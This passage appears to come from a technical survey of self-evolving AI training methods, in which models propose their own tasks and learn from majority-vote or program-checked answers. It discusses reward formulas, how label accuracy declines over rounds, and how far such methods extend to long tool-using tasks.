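| Recovering data from a damaged file | The original file | The damage may have destroyed information the solver needs |
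| Handling a customer's request under a written policy | The correct changes to the records, derived from the rules | The policy may allow more than one action |
| Finding a fact on the web | The page from which the author wrote the question | Other answers may fit, and pages change |
| Writing a research report or legal analysis | No fixed answer | A person or model has to judge quality |

Real data can sometimes be made to fit as well. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that turns an image into a structured description. A checker tests each claim in the description, and program templates then generate questions and compute their answers. This moves the risk of error from the answers to the description they are computed from.

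### Models that write their own tasks

In a self-proposed curriculum, one copy of a model writes tasks and another learns to solve them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this without any existing tasks or answers. The first copy earns a reward for writing tasks near the edge of the second's ability. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning benchmarks.

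Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, add a Python interpreter. To score a proposed task, the solver answers it ten times. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's main reward is

R = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|.

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree and falls to zero when all of them do. The proposer also earns more when the solver calls Python, up to a limit of four calls, and loses reward for near-duplicate tasks. The solver then trains on tasks where p̂ is between 0.3 and 0.8, treating its most common answer as correct.

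This key can be wrong. Suppose four of the ten answers are the same wrong answer, three are correct and three are wrong in different ways. The task's agreement is 0.4, so it is eligible for training. Reinforcement learning then makes the mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. Majority voting can make a model more consistent, but it can't select a correct answer that the model gives only rarely. Xia and colleagues reduce the damage by giving less weight to tasks with low agreement. Without this weighting and a related change to the training algorithm, the mathematics score was 2 points lower.

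Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics score rose from 55.1% after the first round to 56.5% after the second and 58.2% after the third. Before training, the model scored 49.2% without Python and 53.2% with it, so almost half of the total gain came from access to Python. The tasks also became harder. The solver from the first round passed 64% of the first round's tasks and 51% of the third's, though wrong answer keys could also lower its pass rate.

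Other work has found that labels become less accurate as this kind of training continues. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* cites a fall in R-Zero's label accuracy from 79% to 63%. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that when a proposer explored freely, label accuracy dropped from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. The solver's mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. A version that stored a record of the causes of the solver's errors and filtered labels more strictly reached 72.3% in the fifth round, but its score also declined afterwards.

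The proposer's reward helps explain this decline, because it favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least trustworthy on those. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) has the model label questions from an existing pool instead of using such a proposer. Label accuracy rose over three rounds, even as the model moved on to harder questions.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model that judges answers and improves along with the other two. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. For example, an answer the solver builds by breaking a problem into parts ranks above one it writes in a single pass. Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two. These rankings must sometimes be wrong, but they don't depend on the judge's earlier verdicts, so the judge is less likely to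 reinforce its own mistakes.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play method that uses only programming tasks and verifies them by running Python instead of by majority voting. This check is more reliable, but it limits the kinds of task the proposer can write.

### From puzzles to long tasks with tools

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where an attempt is short and a program can check the answer. Agent0 is closer to agent work because its solver runs code, but its benchmarks are mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They don't test whether an agent can search many sources or keep a software environment working for hours.

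Training on self-proposed tasks has already run into a problem in web search. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver that searches the web, without human-written questions. *False Frontiers* (2026) examines how such systems can fail. If the proposer misreads a document and writes a wrong answer key, the solver can learn the mistake and repeat it on later questions about the same document. The proposer is then rewarded because the solver's answer matches its key, so it writes more questions of that kind.

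*False Frontiers* reports that checking each key with six extra answers from the same model only partly solved the problem. Changing which feedback shapes the proposer's next round helped much more, raising scores by 8.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. The published differences imply that the models would have scored 40.0% and 42.8% without this change, slightly below Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents, which scored 40.1% and 43.4%. The self-proposed curriculum therefore had no advantage over Search-R1 until the researchers dealt with the shared mistakes.

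Long tasks also produce few complete successes. If a task has five parts and the learner completes each part half the time, it finishes the whole task in about 3% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts will contain no success 78% of the time. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) addresses this by having the proposer divide each task into subtasks with conditions that a program can check. The solver earns rewards for completing subtasks, so it can learn from an attempt that fails overall. The method discards tasks whose conditions it can't verify, which limits it to environments where a program can observe progress.

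The most direct evidence for command-line agents comes from Ivison and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-9B improved after training on tasks it had written itself. This shows that a model can improve itself on realistic tasks, but not that it can now solve tasks it would have failed in hundreds of attempts before. Testing that on 50 tasks, with 256 attempts at each task before training and 256 after, would take 12,800 hours of computing time at 30 minutes per attempt.
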